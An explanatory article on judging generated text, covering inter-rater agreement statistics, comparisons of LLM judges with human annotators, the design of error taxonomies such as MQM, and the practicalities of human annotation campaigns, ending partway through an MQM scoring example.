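# Judging the quality of generated text with error categories, human annotators and LLM judges

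## What is being judged, and how agreement between raters is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, translations, reports and answers to questions. Correcting a particular output or choosing between competing models requires judging the quality of this text. For decades, people did this by reading the outputs and marking mistakes or giving grades. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly given this work to another LLM, called an LLM judge, which receives the output with instructions and returns a verdict. Anyone who relies on an LLM judge also has to check it, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters on the same texts.

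Open-ended text is hard to judge because, unlike a multiple-choice exam, it has no answer key. Ten competent writers who summarise the same article will produce ten different summaries, most of them acceptable. An older shortcut is to count the words or letter sequences that the output shares with one human-written reference text. BLEU and chrF, two standard measures for machine translation, work this way. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao note in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) that these measures penalise correct translations that depart from the wording of the reference. If the reference reads "the council will shut the library", the output "councillors plan to close the branch" shares only the word "the" with it and scores close to zero. The output "the council will not shut the library" keeps every word of the reference but reverses its meaning. In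 *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues warn that word matching rejects good answers even to trivia questions, especially answers from chat models, which tend to add extra words to the answer.

### Three ways to judge a text

Suppose an article reports that the council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in March, and that the branch had 4,000 visitors last year. An LLM summarises it: "On Tuesday the council voted to close the Elm Street library in May. It had 4,000 visitor last year." The summary contains two errors, a wrong month and a missing plural.

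A rater (also called an annotator here) can mark the errors by selecting each faulty stretch of characters, the error span, and giving it a severity and a category from a fixed list, the error taxonomy. Here, the rater would mark "In May" as a major factual error and "visitor" as a minor grammatical one. The best-known such scheme in translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which computes a score from the marks. The usual weights subtract 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor errors, so this summary would lose 6. In a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark spans and severities but not categories, then enter an overall score themselves. Marked errors show developers where a text fails and how badly, which they can act on, but collecting the marks takes a lot of time.

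Pointwise judging is quicker. The rater gives the whole output a score, say 3 out of 5, perhaps using a rubric (a written set of criteria). The score doesn't record the rater's reasons. One rater may take points off for the month and overlook the grammar while another does the reverse, and their scores can still match. Scores that a program computes from marked errors have the same weakness. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) describe a judge that flags a correct phrase and misses a real error elsewhere, yet produces the same MQM score as if it had found the real error.

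In pairwise judging, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. If the choice is between the Elm Street summary and "The council will close a library", which has no errors but hardly any content, a rater who cares most about accuracy may choose the second, and one who wants detail may choose the first. The record shows only the winner or a tie, not whether either text was good. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models, has collected many such votes, and researchers often use them as the human judgments in a comparison.

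An LLM can judge in any of these ways. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had the same ten LLMs score responses from 0 to 100, give them one of five verbal grades, answer yes or no on whether each was good, and compare each with a response from a fixed reference system. The appropriate measure of agreement depends on the form of the verdict.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. Let a human and an LLM judge each label the same 100 outputs, with this result:

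| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Human fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the two labels match, here 84%. That sounds respectable, but two raters who each pass nine outputs in ten will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads the text. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

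κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. Both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If each rater instead passed 50 of the 100 outputs, and they agreed on 42 passes and 42 failures, percent agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.68.

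The low kappa in the first case reflects a real weakness, because the judge caught only 2 of the 10 outputs that the human failed. A judge that passed everything would have reached 90% agreement and a kappa of 0. Percent agreement also hides the direction of the disagreements. In the table there are eight each way, so both raters report a pass rate of 90%. If the judge had failed outputs that the human passed in all 16 disagreements, it would have reported 74%. High agreement also occurs with a much lower chance-corrected score in real data. One judge that Thakur and colleagues tested, the small model Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the two raters' combined mix of labels.

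When one label dominates, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of a summary, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and all were within one point of each other. When nearly every rating falls in one category, the agreement expected by chance is so close to the observed agreement that a few items can push kappa below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In safety evaluation, almost every answer to a given question may be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

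Comparing kappas across datasets can also mislead, because kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the judge. A judge that labels 84% of good outputs and 84% of bad ones correctly has a kappa of 0.68 when half the outputs are good, but about 0.43 when 90% are good. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. They gave no evidence for their cut-offs, and no fixed threshold can suit both mixes.

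### Agreement on scores

With scores the size of a disagreement matters, because a 4 against a 5 is a near miss and a 1 against a 5 is not. Weighted forms of kappa take account of the distance. So does Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with more than two raters and with missing labels, and which fits categories, grades and numbers alike. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

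α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same output, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores from the whole pool. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. By convention, social scientists draw firm conclusions from data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

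Many papers on LLM judges report a correlation instead, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's rho uses their ranks. Kendall's tau, in its basic form, is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three run from −1 to 1, and none is affected if one rater is uniformly more lenient. Suppose a human gives three outputs the scores 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. All three correlations are 1, though the raters never give an output the same score. Alpha is 0, because the squared difference between the two scores for each output is 4, which is also the average squared difference over all 15 pairs among the six pooled scores. A developer who only wants to know which output is best can use this judge. But a developer who publishes every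 output that scores 3 or more would publish all three using the judge's scores, and only one using the human's.

This is partly why Almaghout and colleagues prefer alpha to correlation for translation scores. The difference matters in practice. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of the 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test based on kappa. Rank correlations are also weaker on short scales. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Beyond correlation* (2024) that scoring 100 outputs on a five-point scale must produce many ties, and researchers dispute how well rank correlations handle them.

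### Agreement on error spans

Kappa is a poor measure of agreement on error spans because annotators can start and end a span at any character, so there is no fixed list of items to compare. Researchers instead use precision, the share of the judge's spans that match a human span, and recall, the share of the human's spans that the judge found. Span F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

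Measured agreement then depends on what counts as a match. Suppose that in the library summary the human marks "in May" and "visitor", and the judge marks "May", "visitor" and, mistakenly, "Tuesday".

| What counts as a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first and last character | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| At least one shared character | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Any overlap, with partial credit for each span | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
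| Shared characters, counted over the whole text | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

With partial credit, "May" earns full credit for precision because it lies wholly inside "in May", but only half credit for recall because it covers three of the six characters. Averaging precision over the judge's three spans and recall over the human's two gives the figures in the table. The same annotations yield an F1 from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the matching rule, so a span F1 means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

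Perrella and colleagues tested such rules by altering the output of four LLM judges. Stretching the judges' spans made them less precise but raised F1 under the one-shared-character rule. Under exact matching, a small change cut F1 almost to zero, which is too harsh for a task where human annotators often disagree about boundaries. Counting characters over the whole text gives long errors more weight than short ones, although severity in MQM and ESA does not depend on length. The researchers recommend partial credit for each span.

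They also found that how scores are averaged matters as much as how spans are matched. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in their MQM test sets contained no marked error, and a judge that marks nothing scores a perfect 1 on each of those. Computing F1 for each text and then averaging therefore favors judges that mark fewer errors, and deleting a judge's marks at random did raise its average. Pooling all the spans before computing F1 removes this advantage. One of the 13 systems they compared came last under all three of their matching rules with pooled spans and first under all three with text-by-text averages. These figures reflect category or severity only if the researcher requires those to match as well, which lowers agreement.

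### People as the yardstick

Researchers measure agreement among people first and compare the judge's score with it, because people may not reach the top of the scale either. When Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of human annotation on the same translations, span F1 reached only 0.51, even though two spans counted as a match if they shared a single character. By that standard, a judge with an F1 of 0.45 is close to human level. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, the three people who marked trivia answers right or wrong agreed with their own majority vote 98.5% of the time, so a judge at 90% would fall well short of human level.

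Agreement with human labels can be misleading on items where people disagree. If two people split on a pass-or-fail item, a third label has to match one of them, whether it comes from an expert, an LLM or a coin toss. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that on such items even random labels agree with people better than people agree with each other. They found the same effect in a dataset where five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority label of an LLM and the human majority, which seems to put the LLM on a par with people. On the most disputed items, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the LLM and their majority. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the LLM's alpha with them was 0.83. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 only because the researchers selected them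 for unanimity, so the gap between the two figures proves little. But the 0.83 does show that the LLM departs from some clear human verdicts, which is not visible in the overall figure. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the data by how far people agree before comparing anything.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Two people who never open the source article will both accept "in May" and agree perfectly. Measures such as alpha were designed for interchangeable raters whose mistakes are mostly random and so show up as disagreement, but an LLM tends to make the same mistake every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran pairwise judges repeatedly on the same items. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly (0.992), but it also favoured responses based on their position on the page, by 19 percentage points over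 an even split. Agreement with human voters does not establish correctness either, because the voters can be wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that two cheap judges matched Chatbot Arena voters more closely than two larger models did. They conclude only that the cheap judges' preferences resemble the voters', which leaves open whose verdicts are more correct.

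### Single outputs and whole systems

So far the comparison has been at the item level, one output at a time. Developers often want something else from a judge, namely to learn which of several systems is better on average over many outputs. At this system level a poor judge of single outputs can do well. Let a human and two judges score five outputs from each of two systems:

| Rater | System A | Average | System B | Average |
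|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Noisy judge | 5, 3, 4, 5, 3 | 4.0 | 2, 4, 3, 2, 4 | 3.0 |
| Partial judge | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

The noisy judge matches the human on none of the ten outputs, and its scores have a correlation of 0.06 with the human scores. But its errors cancel out within each system, so it still ranks System A above System B by the correct margin. The partial judge matches the human on half the outputs but gets the ranking wrong, because all its errors favour System B. Gera and colleagues argue that, at the system level, how errors are distributed across systems matters more than how many there are.

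Real judges show both patterns. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia study, a small LLM with a Scott's pi of 0.66 ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rho of 0.98. Simply checking whether the response contained the reference answer worked equally well. Han and Kim had LLMs re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems. Two judges with item-level kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 each produced a ranking with a tau of 0.89 against the human ranking, so 34 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order. A third judge, with a kappa of 0.05, had a tau of 0.17, with 21 of the 36 pairs in the same order.

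A judge with a high ranking correlation may still be unable to separate the best systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search engines, explains that adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation, because almost any judge can tell a strong system from a very weak one. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found a similar problem in a common kind of LLM evaluation that compares every system with one fixed reference. These evaluators ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even where the overall correlation was high. A developer choosing between two good models needs the correlation among good models, which is often much lower than the overall correlation.

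## Choosing the error categories

Someone has to decide which kinds of error to look for before annotators can mark them. Almost any list would cover the wrong month and the missing plural in the library summary. But suppose another summary of the same article says, "The council will close the Elm Street library because it had 4,000 visitors last year." Both facts are in the article, but the article doesn't give the visitor numbers as the reason for the closure. One annotator might call the "because" an invention, and another might call it misleading. A third, whose list covers only wrong names and numbers, would have nowhere to record the problem and would pass the summary as error-free.

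People who need an error taxonomy can adapt a standard list or build their own from the outputs they want to judge.

### Starting from a standard list

In translation the usual starting point is MQM. It began in 2014 in an EU-funded research project, and a volunteer group of specialists, the MQM Council, now develops it. W3C's *MQM Top Level (October 2020)* (2020), a list on the website of the web standards body, has seven main dimensions:

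| Dimension | What is wrong | Some subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A term is wrong for the field or the client, or varies within the text | Wrong term, inconsistent use of terms |
| Accuracy | The translation departs from the meaning of the source | Mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Linguistic conventions | The text is faulty as language, regardless of the source | Grammar, spelling, punctuation |
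| Style | The text breaks a style guide or reads badly | Awkward, unidiomatic, wrong register |
| Locale convention | A format is wrong for the country | Dates, currencies, addresses |
| Audience appropriateness | The content does not suit its readers | Culture-specific references |
| Design | The layout or presentation is faulty | Markup, broken links, cut-off text |

Older papers call linguistic conventions "fluency" and audience appropriateness "verity". Audience appropriateness is the least obvious dimension. The W3C MQM Community Group's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (2018) gives the example of a Hungarian novel that refers to Hungarian pop music. A French translation can be accurate and fluent, but the references can still baffle readers in Quebec.

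The dimensions divide into increasingly specific types. Accuracy includes mistranslation, and mistranslation includes the "false friend", a word that resembles one in the other language but means something else. The 2018 draft has over 100 types, but the community group advises checking as few as the users' needs allow, and mentions a version with only two, accuracy and fluency. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes MQM Core, a ready-made selection of the seven dimensions and the most common subtypes.

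A standard list is useful mainly because other people have already argued about the boundaries between categories. For example, "I cannot recommend this too highly" can be praise or a warning. The error type is "ambiguity" if the text's author introduced the double meaning, and "ambiguous translation" if the source was clear and the translator introduced it. A team that writes its own list will probably discover this distinction only when two annotators disagree.

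A standard list can also be a poor fit for the task. In MQM, accuracy means that the translation corresponds to its source, so a faithful translation of a false statement is accurate. Omission is normally an error in a translation, but a summary has to leave things out. Even within translation, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) saw a need to adapt MQM for Asian languages because existing taxonomies catered to European ones (*Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*).

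### Severity

Lommel and colleagues define MQM's four severity levels by how an error affects the person using the text. The neutral level covers matters of preference and faults that aren't the translator's. A minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is. A major error seriously affects one of these, for instance by changing the meaning, or appears in a very prominent place. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

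Errors in the same category can differ in severity, so a fixed severity for each category would be simpler but sometimes wrong. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, notes in its scheme that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and harmless elsewhere. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), who worked on a taxonomy of critical translation errors, give the examples of a wrong time for an appointment and a wrong currency in a contract. Each is a single wrong word or figure that might hardly matter in a novel. Annotators therefore need to know who will read the text and what for. *Preliminary Stage*, a chapter of an MQM tutorial, makes this the first step by having a project manager review the translation's specifications before choosing any error types.

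The wording of the severity levels matters too. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used a set of translation guidelines that define a major error as one that makes the text difficult or impossible to understand. Taken literally, this makes "in May" a minor error because the sentence is easy to understand, even though the wrong month could mislead a resident who wants to borrow a book in April.

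### Building categories from the outputs

The other approach starts without a list of categories. Someone reads a sample of outputs, notes each problem in their own words, sorts the notes into groups and defines each group. Other people then try the definitions on new outputs, and the first person rewrites any that are hard to apply. Yao Dou and colleagues developed SCARECROW, a taxonomy of ten error types published in 2022, in roughly this way. Crowd workers marked errors in machine-written news text over several rounds with no fixed list, and the researchers combined the results with their own analysis.

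Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, chose error categories for programs that turn structured data into prose, using match reports generated from basketball statistics. During pilots they tried linguistic categories such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them. They settled on simpler categories: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error (a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion), not checkable, and other.

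Sorting labels into error categories takes judgment. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers edited AI-written prose and labelled each edit in their own words, and the researchers grouped the labels. They put "fluff", "slim down" and "show don't tell" in a category for unnecessary or redundant exposition. They put "ornamental", "overwrought" and "mixed metaphor" in purple prose, meaning writing so elaborate that it distracts from the story. They also put "unnecessarily wordy" in purple prose, although it could have gone with "fluff". A different researcher might have made one category for all text that is too long. The argument for keeping two is that an editor deletes redundant exposition but rewrites purple prose in simpler words.

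People also change their minds about what counts as an error while they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade LLM outputs while setting up automatic checks for them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, so the practitioners could not have written them down beforehand. The researchers call this "criteria drift".

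Because of drift, labels from the first and last days of a project may follow different rules, even if the written definitions haven't changed. A sensible precaution is to treat the first batch as a pilot, settle the definitions, and then label that batch again. Teams that adopt a standard list of categories can have the same problem, because they still have to decide what "awkward" means in their own texts. A new model may also make mistakes that didn't appear in the pilot.

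### Lists for facts, summaries and style

Later taxonomies for data-to-text systems borrowed from Thomson and Reiter but classified errors on a different basis. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses four categories: incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading and other. The first three describe how a statement relates to the source. An incorrect fact contradicts it, as "in May" does. A statement is not checkable if the source can't settle it, for example "after a heated debate" when the article reports only the vote. A misleading statement is technically true but gives a false impression. If the article had added that the branch was shut for repairs for half the year, a summary that gave the figure of 4,000 visitors without mentioning the closure would be misleading. Kasner and colleagues use a longer list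 that also covers incoherent and repetitive text.

The label "incorrect number" is more useful to a developer than "incorrect fact" because it suggests where to look in the program. But the four categories work for any source. Song and colleagues applied them to weather forecasts, ice hockey reports, phone descriptions, chart captions and descriptions of Wikidata entries.

The two approaches also define errors differently. Thomson and Reiter ask annotators whether a statement is true in the real world. In one of their examples, a report names a team's next opponent, although the program had no data on future games. If the guess is right, they count no error. They argue that users care about truth, and that annotators who know basketball can rely on that knowledge instead of searching the input data. Song and colleagues compare the text with its source, so under their scheme the guess is not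 checkable even if it is right. This stricter standard has an advantage for developers, because a program that sometimes guesses correctly will also sometimes guess wrong.

Artidoro Pagnoni, Vidhisha Balachandran and Yulia Tsvetkov published FRANK, an influential list of error categories for summaries, in 2021. It divides factual errors by the part of the statement that is wrong: the action, the people or things involved, the circumstances (such as time or place), what a pronoun refers to, or the link between two statements. It also has categories for information that isn't in the article and for grammar too broken to understand. "In May" is an error of circumstance and the false "because" is an error of linking, so FRANK has a specific category for the flaw that was hard to classify above, though it has no category for an ordinary missing plural.

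Style is harder to divide into categories. An annotator can mark the phrase when a flaw in AI-written prose is a cliché or purple prose, but other flaws involve the whole text. Experts in *Art or Artifice?* (2023) complained that AI-written stories had dialogue without subtext and oddly delayed endings. An annotator can't mark a late ending in any single phrase, so such flaws need a label or score for the whole text.

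Lists of "AI-sounding" features don't work as ready-made error categories because they mix faults in the writing with clues that a machine wrote it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the reasons people gave for identifying texts as AI-written, many of them in the shorthand of Wikipedia editors. One group, on the quality of the writing, has 39 different labels, including both "florid prose" and "flowery". Several of these name real faults, such as "vague language" and "promotional tone", but "writing that is suspiciously sophisticated" is only a reason to suspect a machine. The researchers call another group of eight labels circular. It includes "LLM-like language", which gives an author no information about how to improve a sentence.

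### Few categories or many

More categories allow more precise advice, provided that annotators can tell them apart and find enough errors in each. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 418 errors in 21 basketball reports. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, but only 19 were context errors and 6 were not checkable. A difference between two systems in one of these small categories could easily be luck.

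Long lists also affect LLM judges. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied how many MQM subtypes they described in the prompt when two small Qwen3 models looked for translation errors. With more subtypes, the models found more real errors but also flagged more correct text. To address this, the researchers trained a classifier to pick the relevant categories for each translation. A single main category covered 87% of the cases with detectable errors in Chinese–English translation and 69% in English–German, while up to three covered 99% and 95%. So a long list can be useful for a whole dataset even though most of it is irrelevant to any one text.

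A team can also annotate with detailed labels and merge them into broader categories for reporting. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) merges an LLM judge's detailed labels into six categories. For example, "unsupported", "hallucination" and "over-specific" all count as hallucination. The team keeps the detailed labels for later use, whereas a team that starts with broad categories has to annotate everything again if it wants finer ones. But this only saves effort if annotators can apply the detailed labels without much extra time or confusion.

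### Overlaps, omissions and leftovers

An output can contain several kinds of error, so categories for whole outputs usually overlap. Most schemes require one label per error span, so annotators need rules for choosing when several fit. Thomson and Reiter describe a report that credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Under the guidelines, annotators choose the reading with the fewest errors, which here is the wrong name. This rule doesn't settle cases like "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points", which becomes true if the annotator changes either the player or the team. For those, the researchers used the majority annotation.

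Omissions are hard to annotate as spans because missing text has no characters to mark. Kasner and colleagues recommend combining span annotation with other methods to catch them. One option is a label on the whole output, such as the "missing information" category in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. Another is a separate check of how much of the source the text covers. Song and colleagues added such a check because a system can lower its error count by writing less. In their study, small models that had learned from a larger model's outputs made fewer errors than models of the same size without this training. They also covered more of the source, so they hadn't improved by leaving things out.

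Almost every taxonomy has an "other" category, because without one annotators must put unusual errors in the wrong category or ignore them. But annotators can also overuse it, and the W3C MQM Community Group wants people to use it "extremely rarely". *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) required annotators to explain in words any error outside its four categories. This seems better than only counting "other" errors, because the explanations can help in creating new categories.

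### Finding and repairing a bad category

Heavy use of an "other" category is an early sign of trouble. It can mean that annotators are misapplying the list or that the list lacks a category. In Thomson and Reiter's pilots, some annotators used "other" heavily, including for errors that the researchers thought belonged in existing categories. The list already had the right categories, so the researchers told annotators to use "other" only as a last resort. In the main study, 3 of the 418 errors were marked "other". If the errors marked "other" in the pilots had shared a flaw missing from the list, the same instruction would have hidden it, because annotators would have put those errors in the nearest category. Telling the two causes apart requires reading the errors marked "other".

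Another sign is a pair of categories that annotators mix up. Thomson and Reiter had three people annotate each report, and tabulated the cases where two agreed on a category and the third did not. The third person chose a different category 51 times, and 26 of those were confusions between "number" and "word". In another 103 cases, the third person marked no error. Better definitions would help with the confusion between categories, but probably not much with the unmarked errors, which people had mostly overlooked.

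With error spans, a quick test is to compute span F1 twice, once requiring the categories to match and once ignoring them. A large gap means annotators find the same problems but name them differently. Kasner and colleagues saw a large gap on a task with 18 categories of propaganda technique. They also reviewed 108 annotations by crowd workers on data-to-text outputs, and judged that 17 marked a real problem but gave it the wrong category.

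"Not checkable" and "misleading" look like a pair in need of repair. When Song and colleagues had three people annotate the same outputs, agreement was high for "incorrect fact" and much lower for these two. Low agreement alone doesn't show that annotators confused one with the other, but the usual definitions do overlap. Kasner and colleagues define "not checkable" as a fact that the data cannot verify, and "misleading" as one that is technically true but distorts the context. The summary with the false "because" fits both: the article can't confirm the cause, and two true facts together give a distorted picture. A revised version could read:

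- **Not checkable:** the text makes a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Claims about causes and motives count.
- **Misleading:** the source supports every claim in the text, but the text leaves out something that would change the reader's conclusion.
- **If both seem to fit:** check each claim against the source first. If any claim lacks support, choose "not checkable".

Under the revised definitions, the "because" counts as not checkable, and the summary that left out the repairs counts as misleading. The drawback is that a false cause no longer counts as misleading even if it would badly mislead readers, so its severity rating has to show that. Annotators should then try the new definitions on fresh outputs, because they may remember the old outputs.

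Some disagreement will remain after any revision of the error categories. Lommel and colleagues argue that even trained linguists disagree about the extent, category and severity of errors because language is ambiguous. They may be right, but a team can't tell how much of its disagreement is unavoidable until it has fixed the definitions that plainly overlap.

### Categories written by an LLM

Reading outputs and sorting notes is slow, and an LLM can do both. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that turns a set of outputs into a list of error types with counts. It starts with the outputs that scored badly on the task's usual measure. For each one, an LLM receives the user's request, a correct answer and the faulty output, and describes the most important problem in a sentence or two, without a list of possible errors to choose from.

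The LLM then goes through these descriptions one at a time. If a description fits an error type already on the list, the LLM adds one to that type's count. Otherwise, it adds a new type and writes a name and definition for it. This imitates how a person might sort a pile of notes. The researchers also tried giving the LLM all the descriptions at once, but this failed on larger datasets and with weaker models. Standard statistical clustering also did poorly.

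To test the first step, the researchers wrote their own explanations for 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, including translation, mathematics and question answering. Another LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each model's explanation described the same problem as the human one. The explanations matched in 66% of cases for GPT-4o, 69% for the open model Qwen-2.5-32B and 31% for a very small Qwen model. Using an LLM to judge the matches adds some error, as strong commercial LLMs agreed with a person 85–90% of the time on 50 cases. The test was also easier than ordinary practice in that the human annotators skipped outputs with more than one problem.

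The LLM's finished lists resembled the human ones. For a task of rewriting toxic sentences politely, the person listed "sentence not detoxified" and "changed meaning of a sentence", and GPT-4o's corresponding categories were "Inadequate Toxicity Mitigation" and "Contextual Meaning Alteration". The LLM's names are vaguer, which matters if annotators will work from them.

At the accuracy in the study, about a third of the descriptions that went into the sorting were wrong, and a wrong description can inflate a category or create one for an error that never happened. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably misread fewer cases, and a person can catch these mistakes by reading a few of the outputs behind each category. Missing categories are harder to notice. The procedure examines only outputs that already scored badly, so if the usual measure overlooks misleading summaries,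 the list will have no category for them.

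## Collecting error annotations from people

Once a team has chosen its error categories, annotators apply them to hundreds or thousands of outputs. The organisers write guidelines, train the annotators, run a pilot, decide who sees which texts, and check the work as it comes in. Much of what researchers know about these steps comes from machine translation, where the annual WMT conference ranks systems by human judgment.

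### Guidelines, training and a pilot round

Guidelines settle small questions that annotators would otherwise answer differently, such as whether to select "May" or "in May", or whether a wrong name that appears twice counts as one error or two. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested guidelines for a newer version of ESA. Under these guidelines, annotators mark each error separately, treat any unsupported addition as major, and give a score of 0 to a translation in the wrong language. The guidelines also describe five bands of the 0–100 scale, while the older ESA guidelines described only four points. For example, a translation in the 65–80 band needs light proofreading, and one in the 45–60 band is usable only after substantial revision.

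The researchers compared the old and new versions with one translation on screen at a time. The new version combined clearer guidelines with a more detailed tutorial and a scale in steps of 5. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Annotators also marked 3.5 errors per segment (usually a paragraph) instead of 2.8, and took about 11% longer. The researchers made all the changes at once, so the wording of the guidelines may explain only part of the gain.

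Training items are texts whose errors the organisers already know. In this study, translators practised on translations into English before judging Japanese translations, because the researchers could be sure of the errors in the English texts.

In a pilot round, all the annotators mark the same small batch and the organisers compare the results. If five annotators call "in May" a major error and the sixth calls it minor, the sixth probably needs the rule explained again. If they split three to three, the rule needs revising. The pilot also shows how long a text takes to annotate, and therefore what the campaign will cost.

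### The interface and the assignment of texts

Annotators usually see the source beside the output, with the rest of the document for context. Translation interfaces add a "missing" tag for content the output leaves out. Letting annotators return to earlier screens also helps, because someone who notices on the tenth article that a system often gets dates wrong can recheck the first nine. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free annotation tool with these features. The tool shows interim rankings only if the organisers ask for them, which makes it less tempting to stop a campaign when a favourite system is ahead.

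Organisers can assign texts to annotators in advance, which gives them control but causes trouble when someone drops out. Letting everyone draw texts at random from a common pool is simpler, but a harsh annotator may then judge a larger share of one system's texts than another's. Suppose this annotator scores everything 10 points lower than colleagues do, and gets 30% of System A's texts and 10% of System B's. System A's average falls by 3 points and System B's by 1. This 2-point difference is larger than six of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the ranking that *Contrastive ESA* produced with three translations on screen. Having the same person judge every system's output for a given source text is a simple protection against this problem.

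A third option is to adjust the assignment as scores come in. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first collect a few scores for every system, then pick the next system to evaluate with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With three systems, the leader gets about 55% of the new annotations, the runner-up 27% and the last-placed system 18%. This concentrates annotation on telling the best systems apart, but the weaker systems are scored on fewer texts, which may be unusually hard ones. The researchers correct for this by modelling each score as the system's quality plus the text's difficulty plus noise, then using the model to fill in the missing scores before averaging.

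### Control items

Control items, also called attention checks, test whether annotators are reading. In *Error Span Annotation*, the paper that introduced ESA, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) made control items by replacing part of a translation with random words. Each annotator saw both the original and the damaged version among about 100 segments. Annotators using ESA scored the original higher in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for those using MQM. But ESA annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM annotators.

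Paid professionals fail these checks often enough that one failure is a poor reason to reject someone's work. Only several failures can identify an annotator who isn't reading. Passing is also weak evidence of care, because a person who notices "squirrels tense" can still miss a wrong month.

### Turning marks into an MQM score

MQM's usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one have an exception for minor punctuation errors, which add only 0.1 to the penalty. Take a worse version of the library summary: "On Tuesday the council voted to close the Elm Street library in May It had 4,000 visitor in last year." An annotator might mark four errors:

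| Error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "in May" (the article says March) | Major | 5 |
| "visitor" (missing plural) | Minor | 1 |
| "in last year" (unnecessary "in") | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop after "May" | Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **7.1** |

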